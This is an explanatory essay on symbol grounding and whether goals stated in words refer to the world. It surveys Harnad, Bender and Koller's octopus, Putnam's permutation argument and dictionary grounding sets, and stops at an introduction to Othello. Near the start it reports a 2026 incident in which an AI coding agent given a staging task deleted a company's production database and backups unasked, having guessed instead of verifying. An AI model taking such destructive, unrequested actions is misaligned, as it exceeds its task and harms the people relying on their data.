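# Symbol grounding and whether a goal stated only in text can refer to the world without a shared environment

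## What it takes for a goal in words to be about something

Symbol grounding is the problem of how words and other symbols used by a mind or machine come to be about things in the world. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the problem its modern form in 1990, with the rule-based programs of classical artificial intelligence in mind. The problem now matters in practice because people tell computer systems what to do in ordinary sentences. A goal stated in words is useful only if the system links the words to the same things as the person who wrote them.

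To follow the instruction "delete the old backup", an agent (a system that acts, observes the effects and adapts) needs to know what kind of thing each word stands for. A backup is a copy of data kept for restoring the original, and "old" could mean either that the copy dates from long ago or that a newer one has replaced it. The agent also needs to know which backup the speaker means, since a company may have dozens on several machines. Knowing what the words mean is not enough to identify it, because a dictionary does not list the file that a server wrote last Tuesday. A full listing of the disk is not enough either if the agent does not know what makes a file a backup.

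With the goal "keep the patient well", the difficulty shifts to the word "well". On a ward with one bed, it is clear who the patient is, but "well" could mean normal readings on the monitor, freedom from pain, or whatever the patient herself would call a decent life. A machine that keeps the readings normal while the patient suffers has attached "well" to the wrong property.

An agent can know what kind of thing it is dealing with and still act on the wrong one, as an accident in April 2026 shows. PocketOS, which runs software for car rental firms, had given an AI coding agent a routine task in its staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. According to the founder's statement in Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026), the agent deleted the live production database and its backups with a single command to the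 cloud host, Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. On Railway's blog, Abdelwahab wrote that a human knows "production" and "staging" are different even where the software treats them alike, while an agent often lacks the distinction or has a wrong model of it. Tom's Guide's *'I guessed instead of verifying'* reproduces the agent's own explanation, which was that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only".

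A language model's after-the-fact explanation is weak evidence of what caused its action. But this one fits the facts, since the agent had an adequate idea of what a storage volume is and what deleting one does, and it deleted the wrong one. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reports that PocketOS later got its data back, and that Railway now holds every deletion for 48 hours so that customers can undo it, a safeguard that works whatever the agent takes its words to refer to.

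### The terms

An expression's referent is the thing, kind or property it is about, and reference is the relation between the two. Form is the observable side of language, such as strings of letters, considered apart from what they are about. For example, the form of the word "backup" is its six letters, and a referent of the word is the copy on the disk.

A goal specification is whatever someone gives an agent to tell it what to bring about. It may be a sentence, a numerical reward or a set of demonstrations. A shared environment is a physical, simulated or digital setting that the speaker and agent can both observe or act on, and that both believe they share. A hospital ward can be one, and so can a file system whose contents both can list. A world model is a representation inside a system that the system uses and from which an observer could recover the state of the process behind the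 data. A program that reads only lists of chess moves has a world model if its internal activity encodes the position on the board and its output depends on that encoding.

A correct action is not enough to show that an agent's words have the right referents. *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims* (Quigley and Maynard, 2026) gives the example of an agent told to "Pick up the red mug". If the agent brings the mug, it may have learned only that combination of words and would fail on a new combination of familiar ones. It may instead be relying on an incidental cue, or the observer may be supplying the meaning. In a small simulated grid, the paper's test agent interpreted each basic symbol accurately but failed on a combination withheld from it. It would have succeeded if it had combined its own interpretations by the stated rule. So an agent's deleting the right backup today is only limited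 evidence that it will handle a slightly different request correctly.

### How a language model learns its words

Most of the systems that now take instructions in words have a language model at their core. This is a large neural network that learns in two phases. In the first, called pretraining, software cuts an enormous body of text into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The network estimates a probability for every token that could come next, compares its estimate with the token that did come next, and adjusts its parameters to make that token more probable in that context. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, write the quantity that training makes as large as possible as

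L(U) = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

where U is the text, uᵢ its i-th token, k the number of earlier tokens that the model takes into account, and Θ the model's parameters. Everything in the sum is either a token or a parameter. No backup and no patient enters into it.

In the second phase, posttraining, developers train the model first on examples of instructions and good responses, then on feedback. In the most common method, people judge the model's answers, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Another AI system can replace the human judges. For mathematics and programming, a checking program can assign the reward directly, such as +1 if the code compiles and −1 if it does not. Such feedback adds a standard other than which word came next in a document. People disagree about whether this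 is enough to give a model's words referents, and the disagreement depends on what they mean by grounding.

### Five senses of grounding

The literature uses "grounding" for several different things, and Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, separate five:

- **Referential grounding** is whatever makes a representation hook onto something in the world. The word "Paris" refers to the city, and so, arguably, does a map of Paris.
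- **Sensorimotor grounding** ties a word to perceptions and movements as the same system represents them. "Football" connects to the motion of kicking, the look of a pitch and the sound of the ball.
- **Relational grounding** ties words to other words, as when someone picks up "bachelor" from the sentence that bachelors are unmarried males.
- **Communicative grounding** is the work that speakers do to reach a common understanding, for instance when one asks the other to rephrase a garbled remark.
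- **Epistemic grounding** ties words to a store of recorded knowledge. MYCIN, an expert system of the 1970s for blood infections, took in a patient's symptoms and searched its medical rules for a diagnosis.

They argue by elimination that only referential grounding bears on whether a model's words are about anything. The other four senses all connect one representation to another without explaining how the second came to be about something. MYCIN's rules, for example, are themselves strings of symbols, and two speakers who clear up a misunderstanding rely on meanings each already has. The argument has one exception, for logical words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they license. But such words do not stand for things, and no goal consists of them alone.

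Sensorimotor grounding is the hard case because a picture of a dog seems closer to the dog than the word "dog" does. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a picture inside the system is one more representation. If it stands for dogs because it resembles them, then the resemblance grounds the picture, and linking the word to the picture only extends that grounding to the word. An early version of their paper includes a thought experiment about an implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does over a lifetime. A network that learned to predict the next few seconds of millions of such recordings would richly connect "football" to kicks and pitches, but it would still have learned from records of other people's dealings with the world, as a model trained on text does. They concede that the recordings would carry much more information about the world than text does, but treat this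 as a difference of degree.

Cojocariu (2026) argues in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* that the problem remains unsolved, but agrees that referential grounding is the only one of the five that bears on it. From here on, the term means whatever makes an internal state or word be about something in the world, independently of an outside interpreter. If ants crawling over sand happen to trace a word, the word is not grounded in this sense, because its meaning comes entirely from the passer-by who reads it. The definition does not require understanding or a mind, and Coelho Mollo and Millière claim neither for language models.

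Someone who gives an agent a goal needs more than referential grounding, because the agent's words must refer to the same things as the speaker's. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that the same expression may connect to the world differently for different speakers, who then have to work out a common usage through communicative grounding. In a 2026 post on the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that the contents of a model's internal states may be "partly or fully alien". A model might track features that matter for prediction or reward without categorizing the world as people do. For example, if "well" in some model consistently refers to a pattern of monitor readings, the word has a referent, but a model told to keep a patient well could maintain those readings while the patient is ill.

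### What the system learned from, and how someone instructs it

Debates about text and meaning tend to conflate two questions. The first is whether the words of a text-only learner, a system trained entirely on text, refer at all. The second is whether words are enough to direct an agent under text-only specification, which means telling the agent its goal in words alone, regardless of how it was trained or what it can perceive.

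Whether a system's words refer is a separate question from whether a particular goal picks out the intended object or outcome. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), the published version of Coelho Mollo and Millière's paper, maintains that text-only learners do have words that refer. Even if so, and "backup" in such a model is about backups, it does not follow that "the old backup" picks out one file on one company's disk. Or suppose that only systems with cameras and hands can have words that refer. A robot with both might know what patients, beds and thermometers are and still misunderstand what would count as success when told to "keep the patient well".

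The second question is now the more practical one, because the leading systems of 2026 are no longer confined to text. Van Duijn and colleagues extend the term "large language model" to cover models that process images, computer code and commands to tools. Such a model becomes an agent when developers wrap it in a harness, a program that builds its prompts, calls tools and feeds the results back to it. The PocketOS agent had this kind of access to its environment. By its own account, it could have checked which volume it was about to delete but guessed instead.

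The first question still matters, though. These systems begin with pretraining, much of it on text, and van Duijn and colleagues list whether a model's knowledge comes mostly from that phase as an open question. If words learned from text have no referents, adding a camera has to help supply them. If the words already have referents, the camera may be needed mainly to find the particular thing.

### Why use language to state goals at all

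Instead of stating a goal in words, an engineer could write it as a formula or have the machine infer it by watching people. LaCroix (2024) argues in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* that neither method is enough for complex systems, and that robust value alignment requires linguistic communication. Value alignment means making an artificial system's objectives match those of the people it serves.

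LaCroix's first argument is about unequal information. Economists speak of a principal-agent problem when one party, the principal, appoints another, the agent, to act for it and the result is not what the principal wanted. Conflicting interests alone do not cause this problem. LaCroix cites a result from the economists Laffont and Martimort showing that if the agent has no private information, the principal can write a contract that makes even an agent with opposed interests do exactly what the principal would have done. The problem can also arise without conflict. Suppose the principal picks a number and both parties are paid if the agent guesses it. Their interests coincide completely, but the agent will probably still guess wrong because only the principal knows the number.

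If unequal information causes the problem, the remedy must include a way to pass information, and more complicated information needs a richer channel. LaCroix considers natural language uniquely rich because it is compositional. The meaning of a phrase depends on the meanings of its parts and how they combine, so a speaker can build a new phrase as specific as the case requires.

The second argument concerns objective functions, the formulas that training maximises or minimises. An objective function is a proxy for what the designers want, but to the system it doesn't stand for anything further. LaCroix compares this with older symbolic programs, which broke down because programmers had to write every rule by hand. Modern systems learn their rules, but someone still fixes the objective in advance, while people's values change over time. One alternative is inverse reinforcement learning, which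 infers from observed behaviour the reward that would explain it. LaCroix objects that many rewards explain the same behaviour, that the method wrongly assumes people act optimally, and that asking people what they prefer is much faster than watching them.

The arguments establish somewhat less than the thesis. The contract result holds within an economic model, as LaCroix acknowledges, and it assumes an agent that responds to the terms of a contract. Showing that information must be conveyed also doesn't show that language must convey it, since language may be the best channel available without being the only possible one. LaCroix's weaker fallback claim, that linguistic communication is highly valuable for alignment, seems well supported.

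Even the strong thesis would not settle whether language is enough, and LaCroix considers it obvious that language alone is not. His guessing game helps show part of what is missing. In the game, the principal only has to say "seven" for both parties to win, because both already use the word for the same number. "Keep the patient well" conveys only as much as the principal and agent both understand by "well". Language can close a gap in information provided its words already have the same referents for speaker and agent.

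LaCroix doubts that language models meet this condition. He holds that their output is, in a real sense, literally meaningless, although he adds that his thesis requires only a functional command of language. The systems that van Duijn and colleagues describe, which write code and operate tools on written instructions, plainly have much of that command. It is harder to answer the charge of meaninglessness by citing performance, because the charge rests on an argument that no amount of form can teach a learner what the form is about.

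## The argument that text alone cannot carry meaning

The oldest version of this argument concerns programs that follow explicit rules. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, defined a symbol system as a set of physical tokens, such as scratches on paper or events in a computer, that explicit rules combine and recombine based only on their shape. It must also be possible to interpret the whole system systematically, so that its tokens are about something. A program that does arithmetic fits this definition because its rules manipulate patterns of voltage that a person reads as numbers.

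Harnad objects that rules for handling symbols by their shape would work just as well if the symbols stood for nothing. Any meaning the symbols have comes from the person who reads them, as with a printed book. A person's thoughts mean something without an outside reader, so thinking cannot consist only of handling symbols by their shape.

Harnad borrowed the Chinese room thought experiment, which the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. In it, Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by following rules that tell him which characters to send back. His replies are perfect, but he understands none of them, and a computer following the same rules would have nothing that he lacks. *Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025) objects that the man in the room already knows too much, since he understands his instructions and knows that Chinese is a language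 and which world its words refer to. If that is right, a machine has even less to start from than the thought experiment suggests.

### The dictionary and the way out of it

Harnad's example is a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. An English speaker would find it very hard to learn Chinese from it, because every definition leads only to more unknown characters. Codebreakers have done something similar with ancient scripts, but they could draw on a first language and on experience of the world. Harnad thinks the task would be impossible for a learner with no first language, and he adds in a footnote that access to all of Chinese literature would not help. The footnote matters more today than in 1990 because it extends the argument from dictionaries to any body of text.

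Defenders of symbolic programs replied that such a program needs only a suitable connection to the world. Harnad answered that picking out what a symbol refers to is most of the problem, and that attaching a camera does not solve it. He proposed that the system build its vocabulary from perception. It would keep copies of what its senses receive, such as the shapes that horses cast on the retina. With these copies it could judge whether two views are alike, but it could not recognise a horse, because views of horses shade into views of other things. So the system would also learn to detect the features that distinguish horses from whatever it might confuse them with. Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn this from examples and feedback about the right name.

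The word "horse" then names whatever the detector picks out. If the system has also learned "stripes" in this way, it can learn "zebra" solely from the description "a horse with stripes". Someone who had never seen a zebra could recognise one from that description, because "zebra" is grounded through the words that define it.

Most of a vocabulary can therefore come from language, as long as some of it has another source. For a goal such as "keep the patient well", the scheme requires a chain of definitions leading from "well" down to things the system can detect. This is harder than Harnad's zebra example suggests, because few people could define "well" as neatly as "zebra".

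Harnad wrote that symbol grounding is strictly a problem for models of the mind, not for AI in general. He saw no reason to demand that symbols have meanings of their own if ungrounded ones produce all the performance anyone wants, though he expected grounding to improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that his 1990 argument, unlike Searle's, did not extend to neural networks.

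### How many words need direct grounding

The more words a learner must ground directly, the more demanding the remedy is. Harnad and several colleagues have tried to count these words. *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues, 2014) treats a dictionary as a network, with an arrow from each word used in a definition to the word it defines. If a reader already knows a set of words U, a further word is definable from U when every word in its definition either belongs to U or is itself definable from U. U is a grounding set if the reader can learn the rest of the dictionary this way.

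Dictionary definitions can form loops. If "big" is defined as "large" and "large" as "big", a reader who knows neither word cannot learn either from the dictionary. A grounding set, the words a reader must already know to learn the rest from definitions, must therefore include at least one word from every loop. One word from each loop is also enough. When the unknown words contain no loops, at least one of them is defined entirely in known words, so the reader can learn it and repeat the process until no unknown words remain.

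Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues looked for small grounding sets by first removing every word that defines no other word, and repeating this until no such words remained. They call the remainder, roughly a tenth of the dictionary, the Kernel. Most of the Kernel is a Core, whose words lead to one another through chains of definitions. The smallest grounding sets lie inside the Kernel and are far smaller than it.

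| | Cambridge | Longman | Merriam-Webster | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words analysed | 25,132 | 31,026 | 91,388 | 85,195 |
| Kernel | 2,241 | 2,326 | 10,955 | 9,802 |
| Core | 2,009 | 1,786 | 7,977 | 6,392 |
| Smallest grounding set found | 373 | 452 | 1,396 | 1,094 |

In all four dictionaries, about 1.3 to 1.5 per cent of the words can define the rest. Finding the smallest such set is so hard to compute that the figures for the two large dictionaries are only close to the minimum. *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (Picard, Lord and colleagues, 2013) had earlier put the smallest sets at about the size of the Core, which would be several times larger than these figures.

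The count depends on strong simplifications. It uses only the first meaning of each word and ignores word order and grammatical words such as "if". It also assumes that a definition conveys its word's meaning to anyone who knows the defining words, although Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues accept that dictionary definitions are approximate. A teacher could not teach all the words in a smallest set by pointing at things, because every such set mixes words from the Core, which people tend to learn young but which are less concrete, with more concrete words from the rest of the Kernel. A teacher who wanted only words that are easy to demonstrate would probably need more of them.

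These studies do not test whether the base vocabulary has to come from perception. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), an earlier paper in the same line of work, argues that some nonverbal information must come from outside the dictionary, and allows that some of it may be innate in humans. The later figures show how much outside help a reader of definitions would need, assuming some is needed.

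Harnad (2024) applies the argument to ChatGPT in *Language Writ Large*, a dialogue with GPT-4. He admits that ChatGPT's abilities surprise him and says that nobody understands how it does what it does. But he is sure that it does not understand language, because it has no direct sensorimotor grounding and what it learns from words is parasitic on people's grounding. He guesses that features of language that show up only at a very large scale, such as the circularity of definitions, partly make up for the missing grounding.

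Harnad holds that a written conversation cannot show grounding, however good it is. He proposes testing whether a robot's combined abilities to speak, sense and act are indistinguishable from a person's. He also thinks that understanding a sentence feels like something, and that ChatGPT lacks this feeling as well as grounding. An agent could pick out the right backup without feeling anything, though, so only the lack of grounding bears on whether it can follow an instruction. Harnad's basic position still appears in teaching literature such as *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which presents text as ungrounded for the reason he gave in 1990.

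### Meaning as a relation between words and intentions

The best-known version of the argument for language models comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, where NLU stands for natural language understanding. They define meaning as a relation

M ⊆ E × I

where E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of communicative intents, the things people want to achieve by speaking. A pair (e, i) belongs to M if someone can use the expression e to evoke the intent i. To understand an expression is to recover i from e. Intents are always about something outside language, but this need not be physical. Bank accounts and computer file systems count.

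A second relation, C ⊆ E × S, pairs each expression e with its conventional meaning s, which stays the same in every context. Bender and Koller leave open what s is, requiring only that it have an interpretation, such as a way to test a sentence for truth against a model of the world. A listener who hears e first reconstructs s, then works out i from s, knowledge of the situation, and guesses about the speaker's state of mind.

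The conventions of the language (C) give "delete the old backup" the same meaning (s) in every company, but the speaker's intent (i) concerns one file in one of them. A listener may have to infer a lot to get from s to i. If a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the listener has to work out that this means posing with a hand inside the coat.

Bender and Koller argue that training data consisting only of form do not contain enough signal to learn either M or C. Their claim covers any system trained only to predict strings, whatever its design and however much text it has seen. Searle asked whether a machine that already gives perfect answers understands them, whereas Bender and Koller ask whether a machine could learn to give such answers from text alone. They predict that a sensitive enough test would reveal flaws in the answers of a machine trained this way.

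### The octopus and two stricter tests

"Climbing towards NLU" uses a thought experiment to make the thesis plausible. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An extremely intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. He knows no English and has never seen the islands, but he is very good at statistics and learns to predict what B will reply to A. One day he cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

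At first A makes only small talk, and O does well because such chat needs little more than coherence. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks what B thinks. O couldn't build one because he doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to. He may notice that the message resembles older ones about mangos and nails, to which B often replied "Cool idea, great job!", and send the same reply. A may well be satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear attacks A, who grabs some sticks and begs for help making a weapon. According to Bender and Koller, O has nothing useful to send.

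Advising A in the story takes reasoning and inventiveness as well as an understanding of meaning, so two further tests isolate the learning of meaning. In the first, a model trains on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub without seeing what any program does when it runs. It must then execute a program and give the correct output. In the second, a model trains on English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing to connect the two. It must then answer questions such as how many dogs in a picture are jumping.

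Bender and Koller call both tests ridiculous and unfair. They use the unfairness to show what is missing from the data, since anyone who knows what Java code means can execute it. Experimenters have since tried versions of both tests with partial success, which suggests that less is missing than Bender and Koller supposed. Bender and Koller also cite research on children, who learn words from people attending to the same things they are, not from passive exposure to television.

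### What they concede

Several concessions narrow the thesis. The Java on GitHub includes unit tests, which state what a function should return for a given input. Bender and Koller grant that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. They grant something similar for reading comprehension datasets and for labelled inference data, in which people mark whether one sentence follows from another. Photographs paired with text and records of whether a conversation succeeded also go beyond form.

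On this account, the thesis does not cover most current systems, because posttraining gives a model feedback about whether a use of language succeeded, and many models also learn from images. It applies only to pretraining.

Even there the boundary is hard to draw. Michael (2020), in *To Dissect an Octopus*, observes that nobody has to teach a model to look for unit tests. If the code reads "assertEquals(f(x), ", then predicting the next token usually amounts to working out the value of f(x). The test is an ordinary string, so the model encounters this problem in the course of predicting text. Similarly, if the label "entailed" carries information beyond form, it is hard to see why the words "it follows that" in a textbook do not.

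The last concession concerns translation. Researchers had begun to train translation systems on separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated pairs. Bender and Koller write that if these systems became as accurate as those trained on pairs, it would seem to contradict their conclusion. They add that their conclusion could still hold, because accurate translation may not require understanding. This is consistent, but it makes their thesis harder to test, because one can say the same of any task once a model trained on text has mastered it.

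### What happened when models met the bear

Bender and Koller tried the octopus's emergency on OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. They wrote that a bear was chasing them and that they had only some sticks, and asked what to do. The output was "You're not going to get away with this!" They then put the question into a story in which a survivalist is about to answer, and printed the first five continuations. The advice in one was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. In another, it was to place the sticks over one's head, which would supposedly stop the heart and remove all fear. They also prompted the model with "Three plus five equals", and the completions included seven, six, ten and five, and once no number. Bender and Koller concluded that GPT-2 could not do this sum and, they would argue, neither could any pure language model.

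The conclusion about arithmetic turned out to be wrong within months. GPT-3, a larger model that also learned by predicting text, came out in 2020. The blogger Gwern Branwen gave it several of the same prompts, and according to Michael it got the sums right. With some coaxing it also produced reasonable advice about the bear. Assistants in 2026 do sums of this size easily and, without coaxing, typically give the usual wildlife advice, such as not to run and to use the sticks to look bigger. GPT-3 is still the better evidence against the prediction, because later assistants have had the kinds of training that Bender and Koller exempt from their argument.

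Michael thinks that the GPT-2 replies were poor evidence. A language model learns to continue web text plausibly, and a plausible continuation of a line about a bear chase may be bad fiction. Even a plain statement can be plausible as web text without being true, because people write more often about what is unusual. "Pigs fly" may be a more common phrase than "pigs walk". A model could therefore have learned a good deal about bears that its reply to such a prompt does not show.

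One reply a defender could make about arithmetic is that number words never needed grounding. jacktlab, in *Chess pieces, dog smells, and the symbol-grounding problem*, argues that a chess rook has no meaning beyond its role in the rules of the game, so someone who learns the rules has learned everything "rook" means. Perhaps "three" is like "rook". But this reply weakens Bender and Koller's position, because they described arithmetic as an external world into which a system must interpret language. If numbers can be learned from text, then some of what they said could not be learned from form can be.

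Michael himself gives GPT-3 little credit for its advice about the bear, since the advice was probably an approximate memory of official guidance and the octopus was supposed to face something new. Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, argues that O only lacked more text on the right subject. Suppose that O also listens to two other islanders, C and D, who are world-class experts at fighting off bears with sticks and talk only about that. O could now give A excellent advice, and he would still have learned it all from messages on a cable. Gubelmann adds, citing earlier work by Sahlgren and Carlsson, that most people would be useless to A as well, and nobody concludes that they don't understand English.

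Bender and Koller argue that people constantly form new intentions about a changing world, so the octopus in their thought experiment would have to memorise infinitely many replies. The argument assumes that memorising is the sole alternative to grasping meaning. But coding agents write working programs to specifications that nobody has written before, which they could not do by retrieving stored replies. A system can learn general patterns from text and apply them to new cases, whether or not this counts as grasping meaning.

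The prediction survives in its most general form, because it says only that *some* test would expose a learner of pure form, and no run of successes can refute that. The danger is that anyone who blames the test after every success has stopped treating behaviour as evidence. Michael tells a story that shows this danger. At a 2015 symposium, someone asked Leora Morgenstern, who had helped to propose a test of common sense, what it would mean if a statistical system passed. She answered that the test would then not be what its designers had thought. She was right about that test, which had flaws that made it easier than intended.

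### The claim in principle

The prediction about bears rests on a more general argument that meaning relates words to something outside language, so it cannot be learned from training data that contain only words. Gubelmann rejects this view of meaning. He distinguishes an engineering problem, in which a system lacks some ability, from a philosophical problem, which would disappear if theorists thought about the matter differently. Since the extended octopus can give good advice, he holds that anyone who still wants grounding must have the philosophical problem in mind.

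Gubelmann traces the symbol grounding problem to the theory that thinking is computation over symbols in an inner language. Such symbols would need something to give them meaning, but he argues that English words do not, because their meaning consists in the social norms for using them correctly, not in a mapping from words to things. He adds that there is no good reason to think language models run on such an inner language. In *GPT on Gubelmann on Harnad on Symbol Grounding*, Harnad complains that Gubelmann, like most people, seems to have read only the 1990 paper.

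A defender can better answer that the norms for using "stick" cover more than conversation. Someone who talks fluently about sticks but hands over a rope when asked for a stick breaks those norms. Bender and Koller make a similar point about the slogan "meaning is use": use means what people do with words in the real world, not how words are distributed in a corpus. An account based on norms therefore does not solve the practical problem. Whichever theory of meaning we accept, an agent told to delete the old backup still has to delete that file and leave the others alone.

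*The outputs of LLMs are meaningless*, by Hattiangadi and Schoubye, also defends the claim in principle. It argues that the same words can express different things on different occasions, so a speaker's intentions and other attitudes are needed to settle what they mean, and that language models have no such attitudes. A model's good performance does not refute this argument. But the argument is about what a model writes, and when a person gives an agent a goal, the intention belongs to the person. The agent has to work out that intention, which it might do without having any intentions of its own.

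The remaining step is the inference from "the data contain no referents" to "the data cannot teach reference". *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (Guerzhoy, 2024) questions this step by comparing the octopus to early astronomers, who saw lights move across the sky without knowing the mechanism. They still arrived at a good theory of the planets by preferring simple explanations. The octopus could likewise consider every theory of the world above the sea and keep the simplest one that accounts for the messages. Guerzhoy concludes only that nobody has given a clear reason why this would be impossible.

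The comparison somewhat overstates the octopus's contact with the world. Light from a planet reaches the astronomer's eye, so a theory about the source of that light is already about the planet. O only receives signals about coconuts from people who have seen them. In a discussion question, Guerzhoy asks his students whether O could use the tides, which O can feel, to work out which words refer to them. He allows that this might be cheating, and it would be, because O and the islanders would then share part of their environment.

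Michael's more precise objection is that statistical models often recover quantities that never appear in their data. In a hidden Markov model, for instance, an unobserved state changes over time and produces the observations. A learner who assumes this structure may be able to work out the states from the observations alone, but would still not know which recovered state corresponds to which real one.

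His example for language is colour. Suppose O has learned from the cable where every colour word lies on scales from light to dark, warm to cool and saturated to washed out, without knowing what the scales measure. He swims to the surface and asks A to show him the two ends of each scale. He can now use "lavender" correctly, although nobody has shown him anything lavender. Michael thinks O learned the word partly underwater and partly on land. *Syntax semantics and symbol grounding simplified* makes the same point with an encyclopaedia in an undeciphered script, which is nearly useless until someone finds a short text in that script with a translation.

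Bender accepted part of this in the discussion of her paper. She agreed that a learner who gets a "toe hold" somewhere can in principle learn a lot by combining it with the patterns in language. That leaves a narrower but still substantial thesis, that text cannot supply the toehold. Harnad made a similar claim in 1990, and the dictionary studies suggest that the toehold could be small, at least for someone learning from definitions. Michael doubts even the narrower thesis, because every learning system starts with some built-in preferences among hypotheses, and these might serve as a toehold. Whether they could depends on how many ways of matching words to things would fit the text equally well.

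## How far the relations among words can settle what they stand for

Some theorists think that words get most of their meaning from their relations to one another. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, defend conceptual-role theory, which holds that a concept gets its meaning mainly from its relations to other concepts. One of their examples is the postage stamp, which could be made of glass, be larger than a house or exist only as an online record, so no physical feature seems essential to it. Very roughly, people call something a stamp if they pay for it and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. When credit cards were introduced, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them, because the concept of a stamp depends on the concept of payment.

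Piantadosi and Hill also point out that an expression can have a meaning without a referent, as "perpetual motion machine" does. Expressions with different meanings can share a referent, as "morning star" and "evening star" both stand for Venus. People reason successfully with f = ma even if they cannot say what force or mass ultimately is.

They argue that a model can learn such relations from text because people's concepts produced the text, just as a physicist can build a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement because gravity produced the movement. Whether a particular model has learned the relations is then an empirical question about how its internal states relate to one another, which its training data and objective do not settle.

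Much of this is compatible with what Bender and Koller say about the octopus. Piantadosi and Hill agree that the octopus lacks part of the role of "coconut", and they treat reference as one optional aspect of a word's role. Reference is rarely optional in a goal, though. A person can think about a perpetual motion machine that does not exist, but an agent told to delete the old backup needs an actual backup to delete. More important here is their passing claim that having the right relations between concepts "allows you to determine the reference". If that is true, a learner could get referents from text as well.

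### Reassigning every word at once

An argument in Hilary Putnam's *Models and Reality* (1980) counts against the claim that the relations among words settle what they stand for. Near the end of the paper, Putnam considers an interpretation of English on which "cat" stands for dogs and "dog" stands for cats, with matching changes to every other word. All the sentences that people accept stay true. Most of the paper relies on the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, a harder result in logic, but the exchange of cats and dogs needs only elementary reasoning, and three objects are enough to prove that it works.

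Suppose a disk holds a live database L, an old backup O and a newer backup N. The language has the words "live", "backup" and "older than", along with logical words such as "not", "and", "some" and "every". Now exchange L and O wherever they occur in what the words stand for:

| Expression | Intended assignment | After exchanging L and O |
|---|---|---|
| "live" | L | O |
| "backup" | O, N | L, N |
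| "older than" | O than N, O than L, N than L | L than N, L than O, N than O |

The exchange is a function π with π(L) = O, π(O) = L and π(N) = N. By construction, a word applies to π(x) under the new assignment exactly when it applied to x under the old one. Likewise, "older than" holds between π(x) and π(y) exactly when it used to hold between x and y. So whatever was true of a file in these simple terms is now true of the file that π puts in its place. The same holds for sentences built with "not" and "and", because their truth depends only on the truth of their parts.

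The remaining cases are "some" and "every". If some file fits a description under the old assignment, π maps it to a file that fits the description under the new one. The reverse also holds, because every file is the image of exactly one file. "Every file is F" means that no file fails to be F, so the same reasoning applies. Every sentence in the language, however long, therefore has the same truth value under both assignments.

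The proof works whichever objects trade places. Three objects can be shuffled in six ways (counting the shuffle that moves nothing), and n objects in n! ways. For twenty objects, that is more than two billion billion.

This matters for someone giving instructions. "The older backup" refers to O under the intended assignment, but to L under the new one, where the "backups" are L and N and L is the "older" of them. An agent with the new assignment would agree with its owner about every sentence concerning the disk, but if told to delete the older backup, it would delete L, the live database.

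Asking what would be true in other circumstances would not catch such an agent. Abbott and Hauser (1995), in *Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics*, describe how Putnam showed this in a later book. In his example, "cat" stands for cherries and "mat" for trees in any situation where a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree. If a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, the words stand for cats and mats as usual. In all remaining situations, they stand for things chosen to make "a cat is on a mat" false. The sentence is then true in exactly the same situations as before. Putnam proved that such reassignments are possible in general.

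### When relations do narrow the choice

The permutation argument lets every word change its referent, including "older than". A learner that already knows what some of the words mean can use them to narrow down what the others refer to. Suppose an agent understands "older than", can see three files and their dates, and reads that Alpha is older than Beta and Beta is older than Gamma. Only one way of matching the names to the files makes the text true.

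Now suppose the files sit in a row and the agent reads only that Alpha is next to Beta, Beta is next to Gamma, and Alpha is not next to Gamma. Beta must be the file in the middle, but Alpha could be at either end, so two assignments fit. If the agent reads only that the three names belong to different files, all six assignments fit.

These cases differ in their number of automorphisms, which are reassignments of words to things that leave every stated relation true. If the text states in full which things stand in a relation and which do not, the number of assignments that fit equals the number of automorphisms, because applying an automorphism to a correct assignment yields another that fits, and any two that fit differ by an automorphism. An ordering by age has only the automorphism that changes nothing, so it settles which thing each word stands for.

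A perfectly uniform sphere is at the other extreme. Van Fraassen (1997), in *Putnam's Paradox*, observes that nobody could choose a north pole on it, because no description could distinguish one point from another. People can choose one on the Earth because they can identify a spot there independently.

The vocabulary of a natural language is surely more like the ordering by age than the sphere. Cats hunt and cherries ripen, so swapping "cat" and "cherry" would make many sentences false unless the verbs changed too. This is a reason to think Piantadosi and Hill are partly right. But irregular structure helps a learner only if the learner has something to compare it with and knows what at least some of the relations are.

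### Othello in unfamiliar symbols

The board game Othello is a good test case because its structure is rich but still somewhat symmetrical. Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on a board with columns a to h and rows 1 to 8. The game opens with white discs on d4 and e5 and black discs on d5 and e4, and Black moves first. A player may place a disc on an empty square only if it traps an unbroken line of one or more of the opponent's discs, along a row, column or diagonal, between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The player then flips all the trapped discs to their own colour. A player without a legal move passes. When neither player can move, the one with more discs wins.

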